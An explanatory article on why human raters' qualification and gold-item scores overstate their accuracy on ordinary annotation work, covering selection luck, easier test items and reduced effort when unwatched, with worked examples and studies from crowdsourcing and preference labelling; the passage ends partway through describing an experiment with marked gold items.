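# How raters game screening tests, and why their scores overstate real annotation work

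## Qualification tests, gold items and what a score is taken to show

A rater is a person, or in some projects a model, that labels data or judges the outputs of AI systems. Many human raters work online for a requester, the organisation that commissions the ratings, either as independent contractors or through a marketplace. The requester usually knows little about them, so it screens them. Applicants who pass a qualification test get paid work. The requester then mixes questions with known answers into that work and removes raters who miss too many. A rater's screening score is the share of known-answer questions they get right. This score can be higher than their accuracy on ordinary work, for reasons that range from lucky guesses to answers copied from a language model.

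### What raters produce

In a typical job, a rater reads a prompt and two responses from a language model and picks the better response. Developers use these choices to train models. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of open language models, describes two uses of human annotators. They wrote example responses, which the model learned to imitate (supervised fine-tuning), and they stated preferences between responses, which Meta used to train reward models. A reward model predicts which answer people would prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the main model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation, a newer method, uses the preferences without a separate reward model. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) puts the number of human preference samples that feed these two training methods in the millions.

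Researchers also use ratings as a standard for evaluation. *Trust or Escalate* (2024), a study of language models as judges, had three to five people pick the better of two responses on each of 600 examples. If the same pool of people supplies both the training labels and the final evaluation, the evaluation may never reveal their faults. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) calls that arrangement "perilous". A good result shows that the model has learned to match the raters' judgments, but not whether those judgments captured what the researchers cared about.

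Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, give two reasons why bad ratings are hard to detect afterwards. First, a picture of a cat has a correct label, but people can reasonably prefer different answers to the same prompt, so an odd choice is weak evidence of carelessness. Second, a developer cannot judge one rater by the finished model's performance, because the training data mix ratings from many sources, both human and artificial. The engineers who receive the data still usually treat them as the gold standard. *How Humans Help LLMs* calls this situation moral hazard, the economist's term for a contract in which one side must put in effort that the other cannot observe.

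### From application to paid work

Much of the vocabulary of screening comes from crowdsourcing, in which requesters post small tasks on a platform for a large pool of people, called "workers". *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (Daniel, Kucherbaev and colleagues, 2018) describes the qualification test as a questionnaire that workers must pass before taking on tasks that need prior knowledge or skill. The requester already knows the answers, so software can mark the test and open the task to anyone above the threshold. Requesters often filter by credentials first. *Trust or Escalate* recruited on Prolific, a marketplace for research participants, and accepted only fluent English speakers with a bachelor's degree and an approval rate of at least 99% on earlier jobs. These recruits then took a qualification test of ten examples, and 21 people who scored more than 80% did the actual study, which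 paid 15 dollars an hour.

Requesters continue to check raters after admitting them. A gold item is an item with a known answer that the requester mixes into the work to check the rater. An ordinary item is part of the real work, and the requester does not know its answer in advance. An attention check is a simpler question that anyone who reads it can answer, such as one that tells the rater to select the first option. It catches people who do not read, but passing it is no evidence of skill. *On the State of Reporting in Crowdsourcing Experiments* (Ramírez, Sayin and colleagues, 2021) lists the choices a requester has to make about gold items: how to select them, how often to show them, and below what score to filter a worker out. Some requesters also check submitted work, most directly through an audit, in which an expert examines randomly chosen ordinary items. Experts are expensive,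 so requesters rely mostly on tests and gold items.

*Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020) describes the default configuration of the crowdsourcing platform Figure Eight, formerly CrowdFlower. A new worker began with a quiz of ten gold items, then moved on to pages of nine ordinary tasks and one gold. To count as trusted, the worker had to judge at least four gold items and get 70% of them right. Each ordinary item went to three different workers, and no worker saw the same gold item twice. Someone who completed nine pages would have answered 81 ordinary items and 19 gold ones. Ten of the 19 gold answers used to assess that person would come from the opening quiz, which was openly a test.

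The default also gave gold items more exposure than ordinary ones, exposure being the number of times an item has been shown to raters. Checco and colleagues model a job of 2,000 ordinary items and 100 gold ones. At three judgements each, the ordinary items need 6,000 answers, or about 667 pages. Each page carries one gold item, so each of the 100 gold items appears between six and seven times on average, before counting the quizzes, compared with three times for an ordinary item.

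Requesters could depart from the default. Checco and colleagues reanalysed a job in which workers sorted political sentences by policy area. Only eight of its ten quiz questions were gold, though gold made up 12.4% of all the questions in the job, an unusually high share. Gold is scarce because an expert typically has to write the answers and the requester pays workers for answering questions that add nothing to the dataset.

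### Screens for people who judge AI

Figure Eight's old default suited tasks with objective answers. Screening tests for preference work have needed a different answer key. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early paper that used labels bought from the data company Scale AI, reported that its comparisons had no unambiguous ground truth, especially when the outputs were similar, and that low agreement complicated quality control. The researchers supplied about 100 example comparisons of their own to show what they wanted.

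Later developers used agreement with the research team as the test. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT model, describes a screen in which the researchers labelled material for sensitivity and measured how often candidates agreed with them. They also had candidates rank several model completions by quality. The researchers set soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on sensitive speech and on comparisons, and made the final choice subjectively.

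*Llama 2* describes a longer sequence of four tests. The first covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, took 50 minutes, and required 90% on its opening part. The second had 42 questions on sensitive topics, answer ranking and answer writing, and candidates had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of the answers. In the third, candidates graded and ranked responses in 31 questions and passed if they matched team members' answers on more than 26. The fourth was a writing assessment that Meta's staff marked by hand. Content managers then reviewed the annotations and approved the ones that went into training. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, says it is unclear whether the people who supplied preferences took these tests. That doubt seems a little strong, since *Llama 2* presents the tests as selection for its "different data collection tasks"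 and two of the tests included ranking, but the survey is right that the published detail is limited.

Because the answer key in such tests is somebody's judgement, "accuracy" in preference work means agreement with the answer that the requester's experts would give. Some projects measure it with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Kappa is (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. *D2VBench* (2026), a benchmark of value dilemmas, required raters to have a master's degree, score at least 85 out of 100 on a closed-book theory test, and then reach a kappa above 0.75 against the gold standard on 50 trial items. With two equally common labels, chance agreement is one half, so a kappa of 0.75 corresponds to 87.5% raw agreement.

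Commercial suppliers of raters use the same general process. TELUS Digital's *Content Reviewer* posting, open until 21 October 2026, offers about 14 dollars an hour for rating search results and other online content. Applicants complete a language assessment, an open-book qualification exam and an identity check. The exam is timed, but applicants choose when to take it, and only one member of a household may take part. Prolific admits people to a group it calls AI taskers if they perform strongly in each of three exercises: comparing model outputs against set criteria, finding factual errors and citing sources for the correction, and writing a structured text. Handshake, which recruits for AI projects, sets a minimum score or quality threshold for each project's assessment and usually allows no second attempt. An unofficial copy of Outlier's help page *Why have my projects been disabled or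 removed?*, which is weaker evidence than a page on the company's own site, describes automatic scoring, no retakes, and permanent removal from a project after significant drops in accuracy or numerous bad reviews.

### The inference, and the gap

All of these screens depend on accuracy on test items predicting accuracy on ordinary items. Liu and colleagues derive two conditions for this inference. Gold items should have certain answers, because a wrong answer to a toss-up question is not evidence of low effort. They should also have the same format and distribution as the rest of the work, so that raters behave the same way on both. These conditions conflict, because Liu and colleagues select the items whose answers a reward model is most certain about, and those items are unlikely to be representative of the dataset.

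There is some evidence that screening scores can tell raters apart. Heer and Bostock found, in experiments on graphical perception summarised by Daniel and colleagues, that qualification tests weeded out unprepared workers and so raised the quality of the output. Liu and colleagues tested attention checks and realistic gold items on 90 annotators recruited through Prolific. For each kind of check, they compared annotators who got every check right with those who missed at least one. The difference in the two groups' accuracy on the remaining questions was larger when the checks were realistic gold items.

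Using a screening score to rank raters assumes less than using it to estimate their accuracy. Suppose every rater's accuracy on ordinary items were exactly 15 points below their screening score. The test would rank the raters perfectly, but a requester who took an average score of 92% as the accuracy of the dataset would have nearly three times as many errors as expected (23% instead of 8%). The screening gap, which is the admitted raters' screening score minus their accuracy on ordinary items, measures this overestimate.

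Four quantities are enough to take the gap apart, each of them an average over the same admitted raters:

- S is the score they obtained on qualification or gold items.
- T is their true accuracy on items of that type, working unaided and with full care.
- R is their true accuracy on ordinary items, again unaided and with full care.
- W is the accuracy of the work they actually deliver on ordinary items.

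The gap is then

S − W = (S − T) + (T − R) + (R − W).

T and R each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. The split is therefore an identity and holds whatever the causes are.

S − T is the part of the score that the raters' own ability does not explain. Luck raises it among raters who pass, because some people pass by guessing well while others of equal ability guess badly and fail. Cheating also raises it, whether raters get answers from another rater or a language model, or have someone else take the whole test. Rushing through the test lowers it.

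T − R is a property of the items and doesn't involve dishonesty. It is positive when test items are easier than ordinary ones for the same person making the same effort, and negative when the requester has filled the test with hard cases.

R − W covers the effect of raters putting in less effort, or handing the work over to someone or something else, once the work is under way. Psychologists who study job performance distinguish maximum performance, what people achieve when they know they are being tested, from typical performance, what they achieve day to day. T and R describe maximum performance, and W describes typical performance.

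A model in Liu and colleagues' paper shows how reduced effort lowers accuracy. On each comparison, the rater is either fully committed, with probability θ, or picks one of the two responses at random. If accuracy with full care is R, the delivered accuracy is W = θR + (1 − θ)/2, so the loss is R − W = (1 − θ)(R − ½). A rater who is 85% accurate with full care but attends to only four items in five delivers 78%. The model uses the same θ for gold and ordinary items, and a screening test makes the same assumption when its gold score is used to predict accuracy on ordinary work. A rater who can recognise the gold items may have a higher θ for them than for everything else, and the gold score then reflects only the higher θ.

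The third term can also be negative. If raters pass ordinary items to a language model that is better at them than they are, W rises above R and the gap narrows. Suppose, with invented figures, that S is 91%, T 85%, R 81% and W 72%. The gap is 19 points, with 6 from the first term, 4 from the second and 9 from the third. If the same raters then use a model that lifts W to 86%, the third term becomes −5 and the gap shrinks to 5 points. The first two terms are unchanged, and the requester is no longer paying for the human judgement it screened for.

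A requester normally has only S of the four quantities. An audit gives an estimate of W, and therefore of the whole gap between S and W. To divide that gap into its parts, the requester would need to bring admitted raters back for a supervised session, with no outside help and a good reason to try hard. The raters would answer two sets of fresh items, one written like the test to estimate T, and one drawn at random from the ordinary work, with reference answers from experts, to estimate R.

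## Why scores fall after selection even when nobody cheats

A requester who admits only high scorers should expect those raters to become less accurate after the test, even if they are all honest and keep working just as hard. Part of the fall is statistical, and the rest occurs because ordinary items can be less clear than test items or take more work.

### Lucky passes

Regression to the mean is the tendency of people picked for an extreme result to score closer to the average when tested again. A test score reflects both skill and luck. Raters who pass have, on average, had better luck than usual, and that luck does not carry over to the next set of items.

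Suppose half of the applicants are 90% accurate on every kind of item and the other half are 70% accurate. The test has ten items, and nine correct answers are enough to pass. The chance that a rater with accuracy p gets exactly k items right is

C(10, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(10 − k),

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of ten. A strong rater gets all ten right with probability 0.349 and exactly nine with probability 0.387, so 73.6% of the strong group pass. For the weak group the two probabilities are 0.028 and 0.121, and 14.9% pass.

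Of 1,000 applicants, about 368 strong raters and 75 weak ones pass. They average 94.3% on the test. Their true accuracy is (368 × 90% + 75 × 70%) / 443, or 86.6%, which is also what they would average on a second test with fresh items. The gap is 7.6 points (calculated before rounding). Since T, R and W are all equal here, the entire gap is S − T, the first term of the split.

The weak raters who passed account for only about half of this gap. They average 91.9% on the test, almost 22 points above their true accuracy, but they make up just 17% of the passers. The strong passers' scores are also too high, averaging 94.7%, because strong raters who had bad luck failed and aren't counted in the average. If no weak rater had applied, the gap would still have been 4.7 points. Even the raters who got ten out of ten have a true accuracy of only 88.5% on average.

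Luck affects scores less on a longer test. Every row of the table uses the same applicants but a different test length, and the last row also changes the pass mark.

| Correct answers needed | Strong raters who pass | Weak raters who pass | Passers' test score | Passers' true accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 73.6% | 14.9% | 94.3% | 86.6% | 7.6 |
| 18 of 20 | 67.7% | 3.5% | 93.7% | 89.0% | 4.7 |
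| 36 of 40 | 62.9% | 0.3% | 92.9% | 89.9% | 3.0 |
| 33 of 40 | 95.8% | 5.5% | 90.1% | 88.9% | 1.2 |

With 40 items and the same 90% pass mark, hardly any weak raters get in, and the remaining 3-point gap between test score and true accuracy comes almost entirely from strong raters who did a little better than usual. But 37% of the strong raters now fail, up from 26%, because the pass mark equals their true accuracy. A requester who can use 40 items would do better to lower the mark to 33 correct. Nearly all the strong raters then pass, few weak ones do, and the score is within about a point of true accuracy.

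The applicant pool matters as much as the test. If only one applicant in ten is strong, those who pass the ten-item test score 92.9% on average, but their true accuracy is 77.1%, a gap of 15.8 points. Almost two-thirds of them are weak raters who got lucky. Only 21% of this pool passes, compared with 44% before, so a requester could easily mistake a poor pool for a rigorous test.

*How Much Spam Can You Take?* (Vuurens, de Vries and Eickhoff) studied workers who judged how relevant documents were to search queries. It calls gold sets a "coarse instrument" because a few questions can decide whether a worker stays, and a sizeable number of good workers may lose their place through bad luck.

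Raters' answers to gold questions after admission are free of this bias as long as the requester leaves out the answers that decided admission. Figure Eight's default settings counted both together. Later gold scores can also become inflated, though less obviously, because each time the requester removes the raters with the lowest gold scores, those who remain have again had better luck than average.

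### Test items and ordinary items

In the example, every item was equally hard. Real gold items need answers that the requester can defend, so requesters tend to choose clear cases. The resulting difference is the second term of the split, T − R.

A formula from Liu and colleagues gives an idea of its possible size. It adapts the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choices between pairs, in which each response has an underlying quality score r. A rater prefers the first response with probability

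1 / (1 + exp(−θ(r₁ − r₂))),

where θ runs from 0 for a rater who chooses at random to 1 for a fully committed one. If the better response leads by 3 units, a fully committed rater picks it 95% of the time. If it leads by half a unit, the same rater picks it 62% of the time. A test made of the first kind of pair would overstate accuracy on the second kind by 33 points without any change in care.

If θ falls to one half, accuracy drops by about 13 points to 82% on the clear pair, and by about 6 points to 56% on the close one. Clear items are therefore good at exposing low effort, which is what Liu and colleagues want them for, but they are a poor guide to how often the same rater gets close calls right.

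Liu and colleagues also tested a reward model on six sets of human preferences. For the 10% of pairs the model was most certain about, its predictions matched the human labels more than 90% of the time in most of the datasets. The match was substantially worse over all pairs. The reward model's own errors probably account for some of that difference, so it does not directly measure the raters' performance. But if raters had guessed on the pairs the model was most certain about, it would have matched only about half of their labels, so a match above 90% means they were far from guessing.

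*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which trained models on comparisons between summaries, has better figures for human judges. The researchers agreed about 80% of the time on the easiest comparisons, between a summary written by a person and one from a baseline model, and about 65% of the time on the hardest, between two summaries from the same trained model. They set the standard themselves, so a lack of qualification is unlikely to explain the disagreement. When they discussed the cases first, agreement rose to about 95%.

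We can estimate accuracy from agreement if we assume that each comparison has one correct answer and that two judges reach it independently, each with probability a. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability a² + (1 − a)². Agreement of 80% then implies an accuracy of 89%, and 65% implies 77%. Under this assumption, a test built from the easiest comparisons would overstate a researcher's accuracy on the hardest by about 11 percentage points. The assumption is crude because judges who share a bias will agree more often than their accuracy alone would imply.

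Close calls are common in preference work because of how developers make the pairs. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, both responses in a training pair came from the same model, so pairs of similar outputs played a large part in training. The prompts can also be unclear. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that contractors marked about 8% of the prompts used for its reward model as ambiguous, although they were told to skip very unclear tasks.

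The criteria can also change after the test. During the InstructGPT project, OpenAI's researchers told labellers to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, then to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A rater who had learned the first rule well could lose accuracy by continuing to apply it.

Scores also depend on how often each answer occurs. Vuurens and his co-authors note that search results usually contain fewer fully relevant documents than irrelevant ones, so someone who keeps repeating the common answer can score well. The mix affects honest raters too. A rater who recognises 95% of irrelevant documents but only 70% of relevant ones scores 82.5% on a test with equal numbers of each. In the real work, the same rater's accuracy falls to 72.5% if nine in ten documents are relevant and rises to 92.5% if nine in ten are irrelevant. A mismatch in answer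 frequencies between the test and the work can therefore widen the screening gap or reverse it, depending on which mistakes a rater tends to make. A requester with a reasonable estimate of how often each answer occurs in the work can correct for this by recording accuracy separately for each answer and weighting the results by those frequencies.

### Laborious items and long jobs

Ordinary items also differ in how much work they take. Half of the prompts in InstructGPT's ranking task were 64 tokens or shorter (a token is a word or part of one), but a quarter were longer than 200 and the longest was 2,032. Labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which gives between six and 36 pairs to compare.

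The best evidence on effort comes from a different kind of work, drawing boxes around every face in a photograph. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments on this task at Amazon. The researchers chose 140 photographs, ten for each number of faces from one to 14, and left out pictures with ambiguous faces, such as statues and cartoon characters, so that every answer could have a definite score. Only workers who had already passed Amazon's own quality check for drawing boxes could take part.

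The score for a face was the area where the worker's box and the reference box overlapped, divided by the total area the two boxes covered. A missed face scored zero. The 24 workers in the baseline condition averaged 73.7 out of 100. They had passed the quality check, but both their scores and the share of faces they found fell as the number of faces in a picture rose. A test with two or three faces per picture would therefore have overstated their accuracy on more crowded pictures.

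The reason accuracy fell is less clear. Workers spent less time per face when a picture had more faces, which suggests that they were taking less care. But workers also spend time opening and looking over each picture, and in a crowd that time is spread across more faces. Workers were also less accurate on small faces, where an error of a few pixels matters more, and crowded pictures probably contain more of those. Some of the decline comes from harder items (T − R) and some from reduced effort (R − W), but the experiment does not separate them.

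Pay is another possible explanation. Baseline workers earned 16 cents for a picture with one to seven faces and 44 cents for one with eight to 14, so the rate per face ranged from 16 cents down to just over two. When Hettiachchi and colleagues paid exactly four cents per face, accuracy still declined as the number of faces rose, and the overall average fell to 69.1. Splitting the pictures into jobs of at most three faces kept the time per face steady, but its two versions averaged 71.7 and 67.5, no better than the baseline. Neither unfair pay nor a long list of faces in one job seems to fully explain the decline. Of the remedies in this first round, only feedback on gold items raised accuracy.

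One might expect the same loss of care over time, as raters grow tired or bored. The largest study of this question found almost none. Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, examined about nine million annotations from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, collected over periods of three to nine months. They followed workers who had completed at least 100 tasks and compared the beginning and end of each person's time on the job:

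| Task | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Describing parts of an image | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers about an image | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking other workers' questions and answers | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Accuracy here means agreement with the majority of three other workers. Hata and colleagues checked 1,000 of these majority verdicts by hand and agreed with 98.2% of them.

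The workers' writing did become more repetitive, though, which the accuracy measure didn't capture. In the question-writing task, the share of two-word sequences that were unique fell from 60.7% to 54.0%. Hata and colleagues report that a few workers, 7% in one writing task and 2% in the other, ended up using stock sentences that were true of almost any picture. Each sentence could still pass as correct, so a requester who wanted varied data would have needed a different measure to notice the repetition.

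Early work also predicted later work fairly well. Among workers who completed at least 200 question-writing tasks, average accuracy on the first five predicted accuracy over the last tenth of their tasks with an average error of 3.4 points, compared with 6.9 points when guessing the group average for everyone. But each task involved 14 questions, so the first five contained about 70 items, far more than most qualification tests. The researchers also did not use those tasks to decide whom to keep for the analysis, so lucky and unlucky starts could offset each other, whereas a pass mark keeps mostly the lucky ones.

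These results make steady decline over time an unlikely source of a large gap, at least on short tasks with pictures, but they are weaker evidence about people who left early. In a further experiment with 1,134 workers, Hata and colleagues rejected work if the worker's score on recent attention checks fell below a threshold of either 96% or 70%. Average scores were between 93% and 95% in every condition. But when workers faced the higher threshold and could see their own rating, 200 out of 267 stopped once it dropped below 96%. The people still working at the end of a long job are partly self-selected, so their stable accuracy does not show that those who left would have been stable too. The attention checks were also obvious by design (one paired the words "A very tall sailboat" with a picture of a woman in a white dress), so steady scores on them do not rule out a decline on harder items.

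### Screened raters in real work

Direct before-and-after measurements of the screening gap are rare because they need both the admitted raters' scores and an independent measure of their accuracy on the ordinary items that followed, and published studies seldom give both. Ramírez and colleagues cite earlier reviews in which most papers omitted information about workers' qualifications or the criteria for rejecting work. With preference data, it is also hard to decide what counts as correct, and *How Humans Help LLMs* argues that existing ways of estimating annotation quality run into difficulties there. The recent Prolific experiment by Liu and colleagues did not follow people from an admission test into later work, because annotators answered the gold items and the other questions in the same job.

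The closest thing to a full record is *A Needle in a Haystack* (Zhang, Mille and colleagues, 2022), a study of how people rate summaries. The researchers recruited 200 Mechanical Turk workers who already had more than 1,000 approved jobs and an approval rate of at least 99%. The qualification test presented three documents, each with a summary to judge on six yes-or-no criteria such as grammar and faithfulness to the document. To pass, workers had to get through an attention check and make no more than one mistake against the researchers' ratings. Only 26 passed, and 62 failed the attention check alone.

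The 26 moved on to an endurance task, which asked them to rate 40 more summaries on a ten-point scale. Twelve finished it. Zhang and colleagues set no accuracy requirement at this stage, so it selected for willingness to continue. One worker appeared to put in less effort after passing the qualification test, submitting most of their endurance ratings in less time than a typical reader needs to read the article. This worker agreed poorly with the others, and excluding their ratings raised the group's agreement from 0.396 to 0.454 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

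All 12 accepted the final job, which was to judge, in 30 tasks, how much of the information in one summary also appeared in another. Eight finished it within a week. Their agreement was 0.534, compared with only 0.080 among 276 workers who had not gone through the screening. Eight workers from CloudResearch, a commercial service that vets participants, reached 0.513. This suggests that the screening worked and that the workers' consistency carried over to a new task.

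To check whether the workers' answers were right, Zhang and colleagues compared their ratings with experts' ratings on a random sample of 50 questions. The rank correlation was 0.03, where 1 would mean that both groups put the questions in the same order and 0 that the orders were unrelated. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.61 to 0.65, which Zhang and colleagues consider too wide to support any conclusion. An interval that wide would be expected from about ten observations. For 50 independent questions, the usual formula gives roughly −0.25 to 0.3, which would exclude a strong correlation, so the reported interval may be wider than necessary.

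GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.83 with the experts' on the same questions, which would be hard to explain if the expert ratings were mostly noise, even though the experts' own agreement was only 0.52. The screened workers' ratings also correlated significantly with those of the CloudResearch workers, so both groups seem to have read the task in a similar way that differed from the experts' reading. Measuring agreement cannot detect a misunderstanding that workers share, and the qualification test could not have detected this one either, because it used different questions from the final job. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding a check of correctness.

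In the InstructGPT study, preference labellers who had passed a screening test agreed with one another less often than those who had not taken it. OpenAI hired both groups from the same suppliers. The screened labellers agreed 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time, and the unscreened ones 77.3 ± 1.3%.

These results do not show that the screening made labellers worse. The researchers selected people for several qualities besides ranking, including sensitivity to harmful content and skill at writing careful responses. They also wanted a team that could collectively recognise sensitive speech about many groups, and a more varied team may well disagree more. Unscreened labellers could have agreed through a common shortcut, such as favouring the longer answer. The experiment was designed to test whether people who had supplied no training data would also prefer the new model's outputs (they did), not to test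 the screen.

These figures also can't be used to calculate a screening gap. The soft cutoff for admission was 75% agreement with the researchers, while 72.6% is how often the labellers agreed with one another. The 2.4-point difference is meaningless because the two percentages are based on different answer keys. To find the gap, OpenAI would have had to compare the labellers' ordinary rankings with new rankings by the same researchers.

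## How raters behave on items they know are checked

The third term of the split, R − W, grows when raters take more care on the items that decide their score than on other items. Psychologists have studied much the same problem in other jobs as the difference between maximum and typical performance.

### Maximum and typical performance

Klehe and Latham (2008), in *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities*, trace the distinction between typical and maximum performance to the psychologist Lee Cronbach, who used it to sort hiring tests. Ability tests measure how well candidates do when they try their best. Tests of typical performance measure "not what the person can do but what he does". In 1988 Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli applied the distinction to job performance. They argued that people perform at their maximum when they know they are being evaluated,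 accept an instruction to try hard, and only have to keep it up for a short time. Almost everyone makes an effort under those conditions, so the remaining differences are mostly in ability. Over an ordinary working week, people also differ in how much effort they choose to make.

A qualification test meets all three conditions. Work with hidden gold items lies between the two extremes, because raters know that some items count towards their score but not which ones.

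Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli studied supermarket cashiers. Cascio and Aguinis (2001), in *The Federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, report that measures of maximum and typical performance correlated only slightly. Cascio and Aguinis add that employees were more likely to reach their maximum when they knew they were being watched closely, but the study seems to be weak evidence for that. Klehe and Anderson, in *Working Hard and Working Smart* (2007), count the study among earlier comparisons that reported little or nothing about whether average performance rose.

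*The Relationship Between Typical And Maximum Performance*, a 2012 meta-analysis by Beus and Whitman, estimated the correlation between the two kinds of performance at 0.42. If both follow a normal distribution, people in the top fifth at their maximum average 1.4 standard deviations above the mean on that measure, but only about 0.6 above it in typical performance. Someone in the top half at their maximum would have a 64% chance of being in the top half day to day, compared with 50% by chance.

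The estimate covers many kinds of work, and the correlation varied with task complexity, the type of measure and the study setting, so the figure for raters could be quite different. But the general problem is familiar from hiring. Cascio and Aguinis point out that applicants take selection tests under conditions that favour maximum performance, while employers usually judge the people they hire on typical performance. They think this mismatch may partly explain why it is hard to develop tests that account for more than 25% of the variance in job performance (a correlation of about 0.5).

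To measure the size of the screening gap, we need studies that compare the same people's average performance under both conditions, because a correlation cannot show it. In one such study, Klehe and Anderson asked students to find the prices of computer products on two retailers' websites, and analysed results from 138 students. After ten minutes of practice, the students worked for an hour and a half on a computer that had games and open internet access. Software recorded what they did, but they were alone and had not been told to do their best. About 45 minutes in, the experimenter came back, watched them openly for five minutes, and left.

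| | Before | While watched | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct prices found per minute | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Share of time spent on the task | 70% | 82% | 59% |
| Task-related clicks per minute | 9.5 | 10.6 | 7.9 |

The students found correct prices 34% faster while being watched than before, and 24% faster than afterwards. Practice cannot explain this, because they slowed down again once the experimenter left. They also did not use better methods while being watched, since their search strategies were slightly less efficient during those five minutes than afterwards.

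This is good evidence that people try harder when someone is watching, but it measures speed. Dividing the number of correct prices by the share of time on the task gives a rough measure of how well the students worked when they were working. They got about 1.06 correct prices per working minute while watched, and 1.19 afterwards. By this estimate, the fall after the experimenter left came entirely from time spent on other things. A rater who is paid by the item and stops to play a game earns less, but their labels need not be less accurate. We can therefore learn little about R − W from the size of the effect.

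Other results are mixed. Klehe and Latham cite three laboratory experiments. People performed better under maximum conditions in two of them, including one by Klehe and Anderson, but not in the third. At that time, no field study had compared the averages. Sackett concluded in 2007 that relatively little research had directly addressed how closely the two kinds of performance are related. A fair comparison must measure both in the same way, at the same level of detail and at the same time. Field studies generally did not do this, and short laboratory studies could not observe long-term performance. Online rating is better suited to the comparison than most jobs because a platform can give the same person the same kind of item in a test and in ordinary work on the same day.

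The evidence is somewhat better on which traits a test taken under maximum conditions can detect. In Klehe and Latham's own study, MBA students judged one another's teamwork. Ability predicted both maximum and typical performance, while motivation predicted only typical performance. Klehe and Anderson found a similar pattern among students, whose scores on a short knowledge test correlated 0.50 with their performance while watched, but only 0.33 and 0.25 with their performance in the two unwatched periods. If raters are similar, making a qualification test harder will select for skill but do little to find people who stay careful after admission.

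### When care pays

Care takes time, and a rater who earns by the item gives up money to take it. A simple model shows when the threat of failing a gold item is enough to make up for this. The rater chooses, item by item, whether to take care, on the basis of four quantities:

- q is the chance, as the rater sees it, that the item is gold.
- d is how much care raises the probability of answering a gold item correctly.
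- L is what the rater loses by failing a gold item, in dollars.
- c is the cost of taking care over one item.

Care protects the rater from a loss only if the item is gold and care makes the difference between a right and a wrong answer. The expected benefit is therefore q × d × L, and care pays when

q × d × L > c.

If q = 0.1, d = 0.3, L = $2 and c = $0.04, the expected benefit of care is six cents per item. Care costs four cents, which is just under ten seconds' work at $15 an hour, so it is worthwhile on every item. It would stop being worthwhile if the rater thought fewer than one item in 15 was gold.

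Now suppose the rater can recognise the gold items. Care is then worth 60 cents on those items, where q is 1, and nothing on the rest, where q is 0. The rater therefore has a financial reason to be careful only on the items the requester checks.

Partial recognition can have almost the same effect. If a rater recognises five of the ten gold items in a set of 100, the other 95 items contain the remaining five, so the chance that any one of them is gold falls to 5.3%. This is below one in 15, so care is no longer worth the effort on any of the 95. The table shows the results if accuracy is 85% with care and 55% without it, on both kinds of item.

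| Gold items the rater recognises | Chance that any other item is gold | Gold score | Ordinary accuracy | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 85% | 85% | 0 |
| Half | 5.3% | 70% | 55% | 15 |
| All | 0% | 85% | 55% | 30 |

If the rater recognises half the gold items, their score drops to 70%, because they neglect the ones they don't recognise. That would still have met Figure Eight's default requirement. With these figures, a rater who recognises a little over a third of the gold has no financial reason to take care over the rest.

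The model also shows how a badly chosen gold item can fail even if nobody recognises it. The d in the inequality refers to gold items, but the requester wants careful answers on ordinary ones. If a glance is enough to answer a gold item correctly, d is close to zero, and even a severe penalty gives the rater no reason to do more than glance. Attention checks are easy by design, so they do not reward raters for weighing two good responses carefully.

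L also varies, because most requesters remove raters when their overall score falls below a threshold. A worker on Figure Eight who had answered 18 of the first 19 gold items correctly could miss the next six and still have a score of 72%, above the 70% threshold. At one gold item per page, those six misses would be spread over six pages, which would also contain 54 ordinary items. One failure has very little effect on such a worker, while someone who is only just above the threshold could lose the job. If money were all that mattered, workers with a good record would relax until their scores fell close to the threshold.

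This did not happen in the threshold experiment by Hata and colleagues, perhaps because their attention checks took so little effort. Many workers probably have reasons to be careful that the inequality leaves out, such as habit, pride in the work or concern for their reputation across many jobs. If care has a private value b to the rater, the condition becomes q × d × L + b > c. A rater whose b is larger than c will be careful even when q is zero.

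Research on pay suggests that raters' ability to improve and their personal motives both matter. Hettiachchi and colleagues review early crowdsourcing studies, mostly of easy tasks, in which higher pay did not improve quality. Later studies by Ho and colleagues and by Ye and colleagues used tasks that workers could do better by spending more time or effort, and found that financial incentives did improve quality. In the model, an incentive has no effect unless d is above zero. Yin and Chen found that pay seemed to make no difference to very engaged or very unengaged workers, but did affect those in between. That is roughly what one would expect if b varies so widely that some raters take care whatever the requester does and others won't for any plausible pay.

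### What workers did with marked gold

Checco and colleagues tested the central prediction by telling workers which items were gold. In the same paper, they had shown that workers who pool their records can expose a small gold set. In their simulations, they assumed that workers would use this knowledge to save time, and they ran the experiment to find out what real people would do.

Workers read a customer's review of a shoe or garment and decided whether it mentioned a problem with size, a problem with fit, or neither. Checco and colleagues call the task rather difficult and its category definitions rather convoluted. Each page had five items, one of them gold. Workers first took a quiz of five gold items and needed at least 40% to continue. When they missed a gold item during the work, the platform showed them the correct answer and updated their accuracy.

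The study involved 244 workers from 46 countries, and no one could take part in more than one of its three conditions:

- In the control condition, nothing distinguished the gold items from the others.
- With reliable marking, a coloured box identified every gold item with high confidence.
- With unreliable marking, a third of the gold items had a red box with a stated confidence of 99%, a third had an orange box with a stated confidence of 10%, and a third had no box.

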